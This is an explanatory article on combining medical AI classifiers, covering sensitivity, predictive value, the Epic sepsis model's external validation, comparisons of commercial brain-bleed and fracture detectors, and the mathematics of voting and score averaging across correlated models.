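# Combining several clinical AI models to reduce diagnostic error

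## Why a single medical classifier is hard to trust

A medical classifier is software that labels a patient or an image as diseased or healthy. Hospitals use classifiers to look for bleeding on brain scans, cancer on mammograms, and early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in patients' records. All of them make mistakes, and a hospital can seldom tell in advance which patients they will misclassify. One proposed safeguard is an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose outputs feed into one decision. Some researchers would pool the outputs into a single result, while others would act only on cases where the models agree and refer the rest to a clinician. Sceptics expect the models to fail on the same patients, which would make their agreement weak evidence that they are right.

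### From a score to a yes or no

A classifier usually computes a score first, and someone must then choose the operating threshold, the score at or above which the output counts as positive. The sepsis model of Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it throughout the stay. A committee at the University of Michigan's hospital set the alert threshold at six, which is within the range Epic recommends, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). A lower threshold would alert staff to more of the patients who are developing sepsis, but also to more who are not.

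Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag. Both start from the patient's true condition, which a doctor facing an alert does not know. The doctor needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if the disease is rare. If 1% of 10,000 people have the disease, the model flags 90 of the 100 ill people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 positive results are correct, a positive predictive value of about 8%. Healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones. If 10% of the people had the disease, the same model would give 900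 true alerts and 900 false ones, and half of its positive results would be correct. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when a disease is rare, because a model that labelled everyone healthy would be right about 9,900 people in the first example, compared with 9,000 for this model.

Sensitivity and specificity apply only to one threshold. To judge the score itself, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients whom the model flags) at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) describes the AUC more intuitively as the probability that a patient with the disease gets a higher score than a patient without it. The AUC does not show where a hospital has set its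 threshold or how many of the resulting alerts are false.

### Three products on the same brain scans

Regulatory approval does not make products interchangeable. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors of bleeding inside the skull on the head CT scans of 3,902 consecutive patients at a Stockholm emergency hospital. All three products have the European CE mark and US clearance, and each ran at its vendor's default threshold. Only one vendor, Aidoc, agreed to be named. Two radiologists had already read every scan in ordinary practice, first the doctor on call, usually a trainee, and then a board-certified specialist within a few days. If any product or radiologist reported a bleed or gave an uncertain result, an expert reviewed the images. The review confirmed bleeding in 176 patients,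 or 4.5%.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity combined with first reader | Sensitivity combined with second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 61.4% | 97.2% | 50.7% | 89.8% | 97.2% |
| Product B | 63.6% | 97.5% | 54.4% | 88.1% | 97.2% |
| Product C (Aidoc) | 90.3% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| First reader alone | 86.4% | 99.4% | 87.9% | – | – |
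| Second reader alone | 95.5% | 99.5% | 90.8% | – | – |

Product A missed 68 of the 176 bleeds, while Aidoc's product missed 17. Because the base rate was low, about half of product A's positive results were false, despite its specificity of 97.2%. A buyer could not have learned about the difference in sensitivity between these products from the literature. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled earlier studies of commercial detectors and reported a sensitivity of 89.9%, which is close to the result for one of the Stockholm products but far from the results for the other two.

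The figures for a reader combined with a product are upper limits. Järlevi and colleagues assumed that the radiologist accepts every correct flag and dismisses every false one, which keeps specificity at the reader's own level. Real readers will do worse on both counts. The sensitivities in the table are probably slightly too high as well, because the team counted the 3,517 scans that all five readers called negative as truly negative, so a bleed that everyone missed would go uncounted.

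The paper doesn't directly count how many bleeds the products miss in common, but its figures allow a partial count. The doctor who read the scans first missed 24 bleeds, mostly very small, shallow collections of blood near the top of the brain. Aidoc's product caught 17 of them. Product B caught three, and product A caught three by one of the paper's counts and six by another. So A and B both missed at least 15 of the 24. If each product's misses had been spread randomly among all the bleeds, that number would have been three or four. Järlevi and colleagues stress that humans and software often err on different cases. Aidoc's result partly supports this, but the bleeds the doctor missed were also hard for A and B to detect.

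Products A and B differed in where they raised false alarms. Of product A's 110 false marks, 85 were on the falx, a fold of membrane between the halves of the brain, or on the neighbouring veins. Of product B's 98 false marks, only 7 were there, and 17 matched nothing the reviewers could identify.

### Why the errors are hard to foresee

Hospitals use a classifier on different patients and machines from those on which its developer measured its accuracy. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the machine by running one commercial product, iCAD's ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used Siemens, Philips and GE equipment. The product scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the best single threshold for the whole programme was 23. At that threshold, it flagged 23.5% of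 the Siemens mammograms and 5.0% of the Philips ones. Its sensitivity was 90.5% on Siemens machines and 65.7% on Philips machines. The Philips sensitivity is imprecise because it is based on 35 cancers, but the shift in scores appeared across thousands of healthy women and remained after the team adjusted for age and breast density. A likely reason is that iCAD trained the product mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

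A threshold that works well in one setting therefore often works poorly in another. The best thresholds were 16 for Philips machines, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens, and adopting them cut the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% without reducing the total number of cancers found. Google's mammography system also needed its threshold reset at new sites, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Retuning has limits, though, because even at a threshold of 16 the first product found only 77.1% of the cancers on Philips images.

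A classifier can also be wrong while appearing confident. It will score any image it can process, including one unlike anything in its training data, and an unfamiliar image may closely resemble the wrong pattern. iCAD's score is supposed to express certainty that a mammogram shows cancer. Half of the screen-detected cancers on Siemens images scored 75 or more, but a quarter of those on Philips images scored 16 or less, which a radiologist would naturally take as reassurance.

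The remaining difficulty lies in what a model learns. Training rewards any pattern that goes with the diagnosis in the training data, whether or not the disease causes it. In hospital records, an order for a blood culture goes with sepsis because a doctor already suspects sepsis. A model that leans on the order will score well in a retrospective test and be of little use at the bedside, where its job is to raise the suspicion first. (Several models can pick up the same accidental feature, and then they share its errors.)

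### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model had most of these problems. Epic released it in 2018, after developing it on records from three health care organisations, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At the hospital's threshold, the model sent alerts on 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

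Tech Brew (2021) took the result to mean that the model is correct 63% of the time, a common misreading of an AUC. Epic replied in the same report that the study lacked the validation and tuning that hospitals should do before they deploy the model. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company also pointed to 183 patients whom the model had flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. The point about benefit is fair, but those patients were only 7% of the sepsis cases.

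The dispute was partly about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. The definition can substantially change a model's measured accuracy, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports for a different, locally trained model.

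A later study of nine hospitals found the model least accurate where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel and colleagues list the study's AUCs, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Kamran and colleagues tested how much the model's accuracy depended on doctors' own suspicions. Its AUC at Michigan was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an antibiotic or a blood culture, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, so the model was least accurate when a warning would have been most useful.

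In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses a different type of model and can be tuned to a hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The second version beat the original at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 in one system and 37 in another, and at those thresholds only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still running the first version.

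### What "separately trained" can mean

If one model is this hard to vouch for, an obvious remedy is a second opinion from another model, but how much it helps depends on how different the two models are. Two models are separately trained in the weakest sense when a developer trains the same network twice on the same data from different random starting values. Their internal settings differ, but they have seen identical examples and labels. A developer can go further by changing the network's basic design (its architecture) or by using images from other hospitals. Models from different developers usually differ in several of these respects, though seldom in all. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial readers of chest X-rays from different companies. One company had trained on more than 300,000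 images and the other on about four million, but both had used a network design called U-Net and relied on radiologists' annotations.

An ensemble needs this variety to make its models' errors at least partly independent. Errors are conditionally independent if, among patients with the same true status, knowing that one model erred doesn't help predict whether another did. The comparison is limited to patients with the same status because any two competent models will often agree simply because both track the disease. Suppose two models each miss 10% of ill patients. If their errors are conditionally independent, both models miss the same patient in 1% of ill patients. If their misses coincide completely, that figure is 10%, and the second model catches none of the cases the first missed.

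In a small Finnish study, *AI detection of knee joint effusion from radiographs*, Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2026) ran two approved products from different companies on 123 knee X-rays, 69 of which showed fluid in the joint. RBfracture missed 17 of the 69. BoneView detected 42% of the cases overall, so under conditional independence it should have caught about seven of those 17, but it caught only one. Counting a knee as positive when either product flagged it therefore raised the number of detected cases from 52 to 53. Huhtanen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the operating thresholds: BoneView, which raised no false alarms, flagged only the clearer cases, and RBfracture also detected nearly all of those.

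## How voting rules trade missed disease against false alarms

The any-positive rule is the most permissive way to combine models because it needs only one flag, as when a knee counts as positive if either of two products flags it. The all-positive rule is the strictest and requires every model to flag the case, while a majority vote requires more than half of them. All three are k-of-n rules, which make a case positive if at least k of the n models flag it. With three models, k is 1 for the any-positive rule, 2 for a majority and 3 for the all-positive rule. Supporters and critics of ensembles disagree about how independent medical models are, but they use the same algebra to work out what each rule does.

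Doctors combined tests in these ways long before anyone trained a classifier. In *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, Broemeling (2011) uses the established names "believe the positive" for the any-positive rule and "believe the negative" for the all-positive rule. The Ottawa ankle rule is a familiar any-positive rule. It recommends an X-ray if an injured patient has tenderness at any of several named bones or cannot take four steps. In *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, Newman and Kohn (2018) point out that rules of this kind maximise sensitivity but reduce specificity.

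The terms "parallel" and "serial" testing are each used in two senses. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses parallel testing to mean that every patient gets every test, and serial testing to mean that one result decides whether the patient gets the next test. The documentation of *rsu.dxtest*, a function in the epiR statistics package, uses "parallel" for the any-positive rule and "series" for the all-positive rule. The timing of the tests does not affect accuracy. Under the all-positive rule, a negative first result makes the combined result negative, so a hospital can skip the second test without changing any diagnosis. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, lists separate formulas for the two timings, but they give the same sensitivities and specificities.

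### Three models with independent errors

Suppose three models each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and their errors are conditionally independent. Each model misses one ill patient in ten, so all three miss the same patient with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The any-positive rule therefore has a sensitivity of 99.9%. A healthy person gets a negative result under that rule only if all three models are right, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so its specificity is 72.9%. The all-positive rule has a sensitivity of 72.9% and a specificity of 99.9%.

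A majority vote is right if all three models are right (probability 0.729) or if exactly two are. Any one of the three models can be the one that errs, each with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, which adds 0.243. The majority vote is therefore right with probability 0.972, for both ill and healthy people.

The same calculation works for any number of equally accurate, independent models. If each of n models flags a patient with probability p, the probability of at least k flags is the sum, for every j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j models out of n. Setting p to the models' sensitivity gives the rule's sensitivity, and setting it to their false-positive rate gives the rule's false-positive rate.

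In the same population as before, 10,000 people of whom 100 have the disease, the rules produce these results:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 90% | 90% | 10 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Any-positive (k = 1) | 99.9% | 72.9% | 0.1 | 2,683 | 3.6% |
| Majority (k = 2) | 97.2% | 97.2% | 2.8 | 277 | 26.0% |
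| All-positive (k = 3) | 72.9% | 99.9% | 27.1 | 9.9 | 88.0% |

Compared with one model, the any-positive rule finds about ten more cases and raises about 1,700 more false alarms, or 171 for each extra case. The all-positive rule nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than a quarter of people with the disease. It also makes the fewest total errors, about 37, so choosing by overall accuracy would again select the rule that misses the most cases.

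Only the majority vote beats a single model on both sensitivity and specificity. Two models cannot do this, because the only possible rules are any-positive (k = 1) and all-positive (k = 2). Fanshawe and colleagues explain that the any-positive rule is never more specific than the less specific of two tests, and the all-positive rule is never more sensitive than the less sensitive one. These limits hold however the tests' errors are related.

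The benefit of changing k is also limited. The three sensitivities in the table average exactly 90%, the sensitivity of one model. The average over the rules always equals the average over the models because, for example, an ill patient whom two of the three models flag is positive under two of the three rules. So if one value of k gives a higher sensitivity than the models' average, another must give a lower one.

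### When the errors overlap

Independence is an assumption, and it usually flatters an ensemble. For two models with sensitivities Se1 and Se2, the correct formula has an extra term:

P(both positive given disease) = Se1 × Se2 + covariance

The covariance is how much more often the two models flag the same ill patients than independence would predict. The all-positive rule has a sensitivity of Se1 × Se2 plus this covariance. The any-positive rule has a sensitivity of Se1 + Se2 minus the all-positive rule's sensitivity, because adding the two sensitivities counts the patients whom both models flag twice. A positive covariance therefore raises the sensitivity of the all-positive rule and lowers that of the any-positive rule by the same amount. Healthy people have a separate covariance, which, when positive, raises the specificity of the any-positive rule and lowers that of the all-positive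 rule.

Covariance has a ceiling. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* sets it at the lower of the two sensitivities minus their product, which for two models at 90% is 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09. For such a pair, the covariance is simply 0.09 times the error correlation, the degree to which the models are wrong on the same cases. Here is what happens to the same 10,000 people as the correlation rises equally among the ill and the healthy:

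| Error correlation | Covariance | Any-positive: missed cases | Any-positive: false alarms | All-positive: missed cases | All-positive: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,881 | 19 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 5.5 | 1,436 | 14.5 | 545 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 10 | 990 | 10 | 990 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a second model under the any-positive rule catches 4.5 of the ten cases the first one missed, half as many as with independent errors. The all-positive rule misses 14.5 cases instead of 19, but it also loses much of its ability to remove false alarms. At a correlation of 1, the choice of rule makes no difference.

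Two models could do better than independent ones if they missed the same patients less often than chance predicts, but the gain is small for accurate models. With two models of 90% sensitivity, the any-positive rule has a sensitivity of 99% if their misses are independent and 100% if they never miss the same patient.

In practice the covariance is usually positive. Newman and Kohn attribute this partly to the varying severity of disease. Every test has difficulty with mild cases and with patients who don't have the disease but have a condition that resembles it. Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection*, ran the two products from the knee study, BoneView and RBfracture, on a larger set of 998 emergency X-rays, 413 of which showed a fracture or dislocation. BoneView missed 44 of the injuries and RBfracture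 missed 53. If the misses had been independent, the products would have had about six in common, but the published figures imply 33. The error correlation is therefore about 0.64 for the injured patients and, by the same kind of calculation, 0.45 for the others.

The any-positive rule found 380 injuries and raised 97 false alarms, compared with 369 and 67 for BoneView alone. If the two products' errors had been independent, the rule would have found 407 injuries and raised 123 false alarms, so it was much less sensitive and somewhat more specific than independence predicts. Requiring both products to agree would have found 349 injuries with 33 false alarms, compared with 322 and 7 under independence. Subtle injuries made up about two-thirds of each product's misses but only a fifth of its correct detections, which fits Newman and Kohn's explanation. The correlation therefore depends on the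 mix of cases and would be different at a hospital with fewer subtle injuries.

The any-positive rule is harder to justify when the same test is repeated. Fanshawe and colleagues studied patients who had taken a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test had a sensitivity of 90.0%, and the pair would be expected to reach 99.0% if their errors were independent. Instead, the repeat test found no additional cancers and added 48 false positives among 1,299 people without cancer. The sensitivity result is only illustrative, because the data included just ten cancers and the first test had missed only one, but the false-positive result is based on far more people.

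Overlapping false alarms also weaken a unanimous positive result. Newman and Kohn give data on two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome in 5,556 fetuses. Both signs appeared in 36 of the 5,223 unaffected fetuses, about three times the 12 expected if the signs were independent. Among fetuses with a prior risk of 6%, the chance of Down syndrome after two positive signs was 81%, compared with the 92.5% calculated by assuming independence.

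With three tests, the calculation needs a covariance for each pair and another for all three together. The *rsu.dxtest* documentation gives an example with three blood tests for a bacterial infection in dogs. Under the any-positive rule, assuming independence gives a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 74.1%, while including the covariances gives 99.1% and 87.3%. The overlap is favourable for this combination because it halves the false alarms and lowers sensitivity by less than one percentage point.

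### Six models reading chest X-rays

In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tried every value of k on six vision-language models, which link images with text. Two were commercial systems, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both since superseded. Wang and Li recorded which of 12 possible findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, each model reported on 856 chest X-rays. They call a reported finding that is absent a fabrication and a missed finding an omission, so the fabrication rate is the false-positive rate and the omission rate is 100% minus sensitivity.

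| Rule | Absent findings reported | Present findings omitted | Positive predictive value | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (any-positive) | 32.9% | 12.4% | 29.3% | 0.439 |
| k = 2 | 14.9% | 30.0% | 42.3% | 0.527 |
| k = 3 | 5.4% | 53.0% | 57.6% | 0.518 |
| k = 4 (majority) | 0.8% | 72.7% | 84.6% | 0.413 |
| k = 5 | 0.0% | 80.8% | 100% | 0.322 |
| k = 6 (all-positive) | 0.0% | 85.1% | 100% | 0.259 |
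| Weighted by calibration | 9.9% | 35.8% | 50.1% | 0.563 |
| Weighted by finding | 5.0% | 51.9% | 59.9% | 0.534 |

Each increase in the number of votes required, from k = 1 to k = 5, reduces invented findings but increases omissions, and the step to k = 6 only adds omissions. A majority of the six models is four votes, and at that threshold the ensemble reports almost no invented findings but misses nearly three-quarters of the real ones. A majority vote misses any finding that most of the models miss, so it did much better in the three-model example, where each model was right on 90% of ill patients.

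The last two rows show weighted votes instead of equal ones. The first scheme gives more weight to better-calibrated models, whose stated confidence is closer to their actual accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash got 39.5% of the total weight and Qwen2-VL, the worst calibrated, got 6.2%. The second scheme gives each model a separate weight for each finding, based on how reliable its reports of that finding were in other parts of the data.

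Both weighting schemes still trade missed findings against false alarms. Of every 1,000 decisions about a single finding on a single image, about 135 concern findings that are present. The k = 2 rule produces 129 false alarms and misses 40 findings, while the k = 3 rule produces 47 false alarms and misses 71. Weighting by calibration falls between them, with 86 false alarms and 48 missed findings. This is a better compromise than switching at random between the two rules, which would miss about 57 findings at the same false alarm rate. Weighting by finding gives nearly the same results as k = 3, with slightly fewer errors of both kinds.

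Wang and Li report that their ensemble cuts fabrication by up to 84.8%, but that is compared with the any-positive rule, which has the highest fabrication rate of any rule in the table. A single model is a more natural baseline. By the counting argument above, averaging the first six rows gives the average member's error rates, which are 9.0% of absent findings fabricated and 55.7% of present findings omitted. Against that baseline, the finding-weighted scheme cuts fabrication by 44% and omission by about 7%. It does not necessarily improve on the best member.

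The table also shows that the six models' errors were not independent. If they had been, with the same average omission rate, at most 3% of the findings present would have been missed by all six models, but 12.4% were. The reference labels are also imperfect, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports at one institution. If a model reported a finding that the radiologist saw but did not mention, it would count as a false alarm.

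The calibration scheme has the highest F1 score (last column), which is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. It may still not be the best choice for patients, because F1 does not account for how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to report one that isn't there.

### Choosing how many votes to require

A hospital that can roughly compare the harm of a missed case with the harm of a false alarm can work out k, the number of positive votes needed to flag a patient. Raising k by one switches only the patients with exactly the old number of votes from positive to negative. The change is worthwhile if the false alarms it removes would have done more harm in total than the additional missed cases will.

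In the three-model example, moving from the any-positive rule to a majority vote adds 2.7 missed cases and removes about 2,406 false alarms, or 891 per additional miss. Moving from a majority vote to the all-positive rule adds another 24.3 missed cases and removes another 267 false alarms, or 11 per additional miss. So the any-positive rule is best only if a miss is more than 891 times as bad as a false alarm. A majority vote is best if a miss is between 11 and 891 times as bad, and the all-positive rule is best if it is less than 11 times as bad, unless false alarms are so harmful that the hospital should flag nobody.

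These boundaries depend on prevalence. If 10% of the population had the disease, they would fall from 891 and 11 to 81 and 1, because more of the patients in each flagged group would be ill. A rule that suits a specialist clinic can therefore flag far too many people in population screening, even with the same models and the same view of how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

The likelihood ratio of k votes is the probability that a patient with the disease gets exactly k votes, divided by the same probability for a patient without it. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of disease before testing gives the odds of disease for a patient with k votes. If more votes always mean higher odds, the best threshold is the smallest k at which those odds are at least the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss.

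Clinicians seldom state such a ratio, but they can often say how likely a disease must be before they would treat it. As *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, someone with a treatment threshold of 5% regards an untreated case as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Net benefit uses this ratio to put both errors on one scale. It subtracts p/(1 − p) for each false positive from the number of true positives, where p is the treatment threshold, and divides the result by the number of patients.

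At a threshold of 5%, the majority vote in the example has a net benefit equivalent to 82.6 true positives per 10,000 people with no false alarms. The all-positive rule scores 72.4 and a single model 37.9. The any-positive rule scores −41.3, which is worse than flagging nobody, even though it finds nearly every case. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026) recommends plotting net benefit over thresholds from 5% to 50%. In the example, the majority vote would have the highest net benefit up to a threshold of about 8%, and the all-positive rule would have the highest above that.

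A false alarm that leads to a second look at an image matters much less than one that leads to surgery, so one hospital may need different rules for different purposes. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point with a simulation that combined an AI's reading of chest X-rays with a doctor's. The any-positive rule had a sensitivity of 90.0% and suited an alert, while the all-positive rule suited confirmation because it had a specificity of 99.5%, though its sensitivity was only 45.0%.

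The largest test of how much the choice of k matters comes from outside medicine. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, finding arithmetic errors in worked solutions, reviewing computer code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Each model voted to approve or reject each item. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations on half of the items, used these estimates to choose k for committees of three to nine members, and measured the results on the other half.

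Their measure of loss adds the share of good items that the committee rejected to a weighted share of the bad items that it approved, where the weight reflects both costs and prevalence. The loss for majority voting, averaged over weights from 0.25 to 4 and multiplied by 100, was 60.25. It fell to 52.50 when they chose k to suit the weight and assumed that the models' errors were independent, and to 50.77 when they also used the measured correlations. Choosing k to suit the weight, without using the correlations, therefore produced about 82% of the total gain. Using the correlations changed the choice of k in 41% of cases, but usually had little effect on the loss.

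This is encouraging for a hospital that knows the relative harm of misses and false alarms better than it knows its models' correlations. But majority voting is easy to beat when one error matters four times as much as the other, so the size of the gain partly reflects the weights that Li and Hai chose. In a screening programme with 1% prevalence, their range of weights would correspond to a miss being about 25 to 400 times as bad as a false alarm. Their test items also came from the same benchmarks as those they used for estimation, whereas hospitals cannot be sure that new cases will resemble earlier ones. The Swiss mammography programme, for example, found that one product needed a different threshold for each make of machine.

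In Li and Hai's theoretical model, nine flags out of nine can be weaker evidence of disease than eight out of nine. This can happen when the models' false alarms are more strongly correlated than their correct detections, because a shared mistake tends to produce unanimity. The simple rule for finding k can then fail, so Li and Hai calculate the expected loss for every possible k and choose the k with the lowest loss.

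## The case for pooling the models' predictions

Supporters of pooling argue that relying on one model is risky. Two of the Stockholm hospital's three approved bleeding detectors missed more than a third of the bleeds, so if the hospital had picked one at random, it would probably have got one of those two. Pooling spreads that risk, and if the models err on different patients, those that are right can outvote the one that is wrong. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, calls this the "cancellation of errors" and compares it to a consultation of medical experts, which Seldin says tends to do better than the best of them. Seldin also credits ensembles with winning most machine learning competitions, and in medicine supporters cite public mammography challenges as proof.

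### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a jury's majority is more reliable than a single juror. His theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every juror must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and the jurors must err independently. Adding two jurors to an odd-sized jury then makes the majority more likely to be right, and the majority's probability of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

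| Number of models voting | Majority right if each model is right 90% of the time | If each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 97.9% | 2.1% |

*On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) proves that, when errors are independent and each model errs less than half the time, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks at least exponentially with the number of models. With good models, most of the benefit comes from the first few. Pooling weak models also improves accuracy, but slowly. It takes about 40 models with 60% accuracy to match one with 90%.

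The last column shows the theorem in reverse. If each model catches only 40% of cancers, a majority of three catches 35% and a majority of nine catches 27%, because the models that miss a cancer usually outvote those that catch it. This is why requiring four votes from the six chest X-ray models detected fewer of the findings present than the average model did alone.

Condorcet's condition, that each model is right more than half the time, has to hold separately among the ill and among the healthy, because high overall accuracy can hide low sensitivity. Suppose three independent models each have 40% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and 1% of patients have cancer. Each model is right about 97.4% of patients. A majority vote raises that figure to 99.2% by removing false alarms, but it finds only about 35% of the cancers, compared with 40% for a single model.

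Most models may detect the disease in some ill patients but miss it in others. Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, proves that drawing more voters from a fixed set of models helps on cases that fewer than half of the set get wrong and hurts on cases that more than half get wrong. Suppose each model catches 95% of obvious cancers, which make up four-fifths of the total, and 30% of the subtle ones that make up the rest. One model then finds 82% of all cancers. If the models err independently within each group, a majority of three finds 83.7%, but a majority of 25 finds only 80.3%, because it catches every obvious cancer and almost no subtle ones. Bax shows that the best number of voters depends on the mix of cases and can be any odd number.

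Supporters can answer that the reversal is a reason to choose thresholds carefully or require fewer votes, and that it isn't an argument against pooling itself. Many of them would not count votes at all.

### Averaging the scores

A vote records only which side of the threshold each score falls on. Suppose three models, each of which flags at 50, score one mammogram 45, 45 and 95 out of 100 and another 5, 5 and 55. Each mammogram gets one vote out of three, so a majority vote clears both. Their average scores are 62 and 22, because averaging takes into account how high each score is, including the first mammogram's two scores just below the threshold. Averaging also produces a continuous score, so a hospital can set any threshold it likes, whereas with three votes it can only choose whether one, two or all three are needed to flag a mammogram.

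Averaging reduces random error as well. If each model's score misses the right value by an independent random amount with variance σ², the average of n scores misses it by an amount with variance σ²/n. The typical size of the error, measured by the standard deviation, is then σ/√n, so averaging four models halves it and averaging nine cuts it to a third.

Averaging models' scores can find more cancers than letting the models vote, as an invented example shows. Healthy women would score 20 and women with cancer 40 without error, but each model adds an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 20 points. At a threshold of 50, one model finds 31% of the cancers and flags 7% of the healthy women. If four such models vote and at least two must flag a woman, they find 36% of the cancers and flag 2.4% of the healthy women. Averaging the four scores and setting the threshold at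 about 40 gives the same false-positive rate and finds 51% of the cancers. The threshold has to be lowered because, at 50, the average score would find only 16% of the cancers.

Averaging the models' scores assumes that a given score means the same thing for every model. In the Swiss mammography programme, even a single product's scores shifted between makes of machine. Scores from different vendors may differ more, and a product whose scores are widely spread will dominate a simple average. To correct for this, a hospital can use its own past cases to convert each product's score into a probability of disease before averaging.

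### Why supporters want the models to disagree

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave supporters their most useful equation. It applies to averaged scores and measures error as the squared distance from the correct answer:

ensemble error = average error of the members − spread of the members around their average

Suppose a woman has cancer, so the correct answer is 1, and three models put the probability at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The ensemble's answer is the mean of the three probabilities, 0.6. They lie 0.3, 0 and 0.3 away from it, so the spread is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. The equation gives the ensemble's squared error as 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16, which matches the direct calculation, (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

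The equation follows from writing each member's error as the ensemble's error plus the difference between that member's prediction and the ensemble's. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel because the differences add up to zero. The proof doesn't assume that the models are independent, so the equation holds for every patient and every set of models. Because spread cannot be negative, the averaged prediction's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever the members disagree. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote, "We want the networks to disagree!" According to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), similar equations hold for other ways of scoring probabilities, including the logarithmic score. The guarantee does not apply to counts of wrong votes, so a majority vote can do worse than its average member.

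However, this comparison is with the average member. The best member in the example had an error of only 0.01, lower than the ensemble's 0.16. Disagreement also doesn't help if it comes from adding a bad model. A fourth model that put the probability of cancer at 0.2 would raise the spread from 0.06 to 0.075, but it would also raise the ensemble's error from 0.16 to 0.25.

Krogh and Vedelsby found this trade-off in their own experiment. They trained five small networks on 200 examples of a simple mathematical function, withholding a different 40 examples from each network to make them differ. The ensemble did no better than one whose members had all seen the full 200. Withholding examples made the networks more varied, but each one performed worse because it had less data to learn from. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes improved the ensemble and sometimes made it worse.

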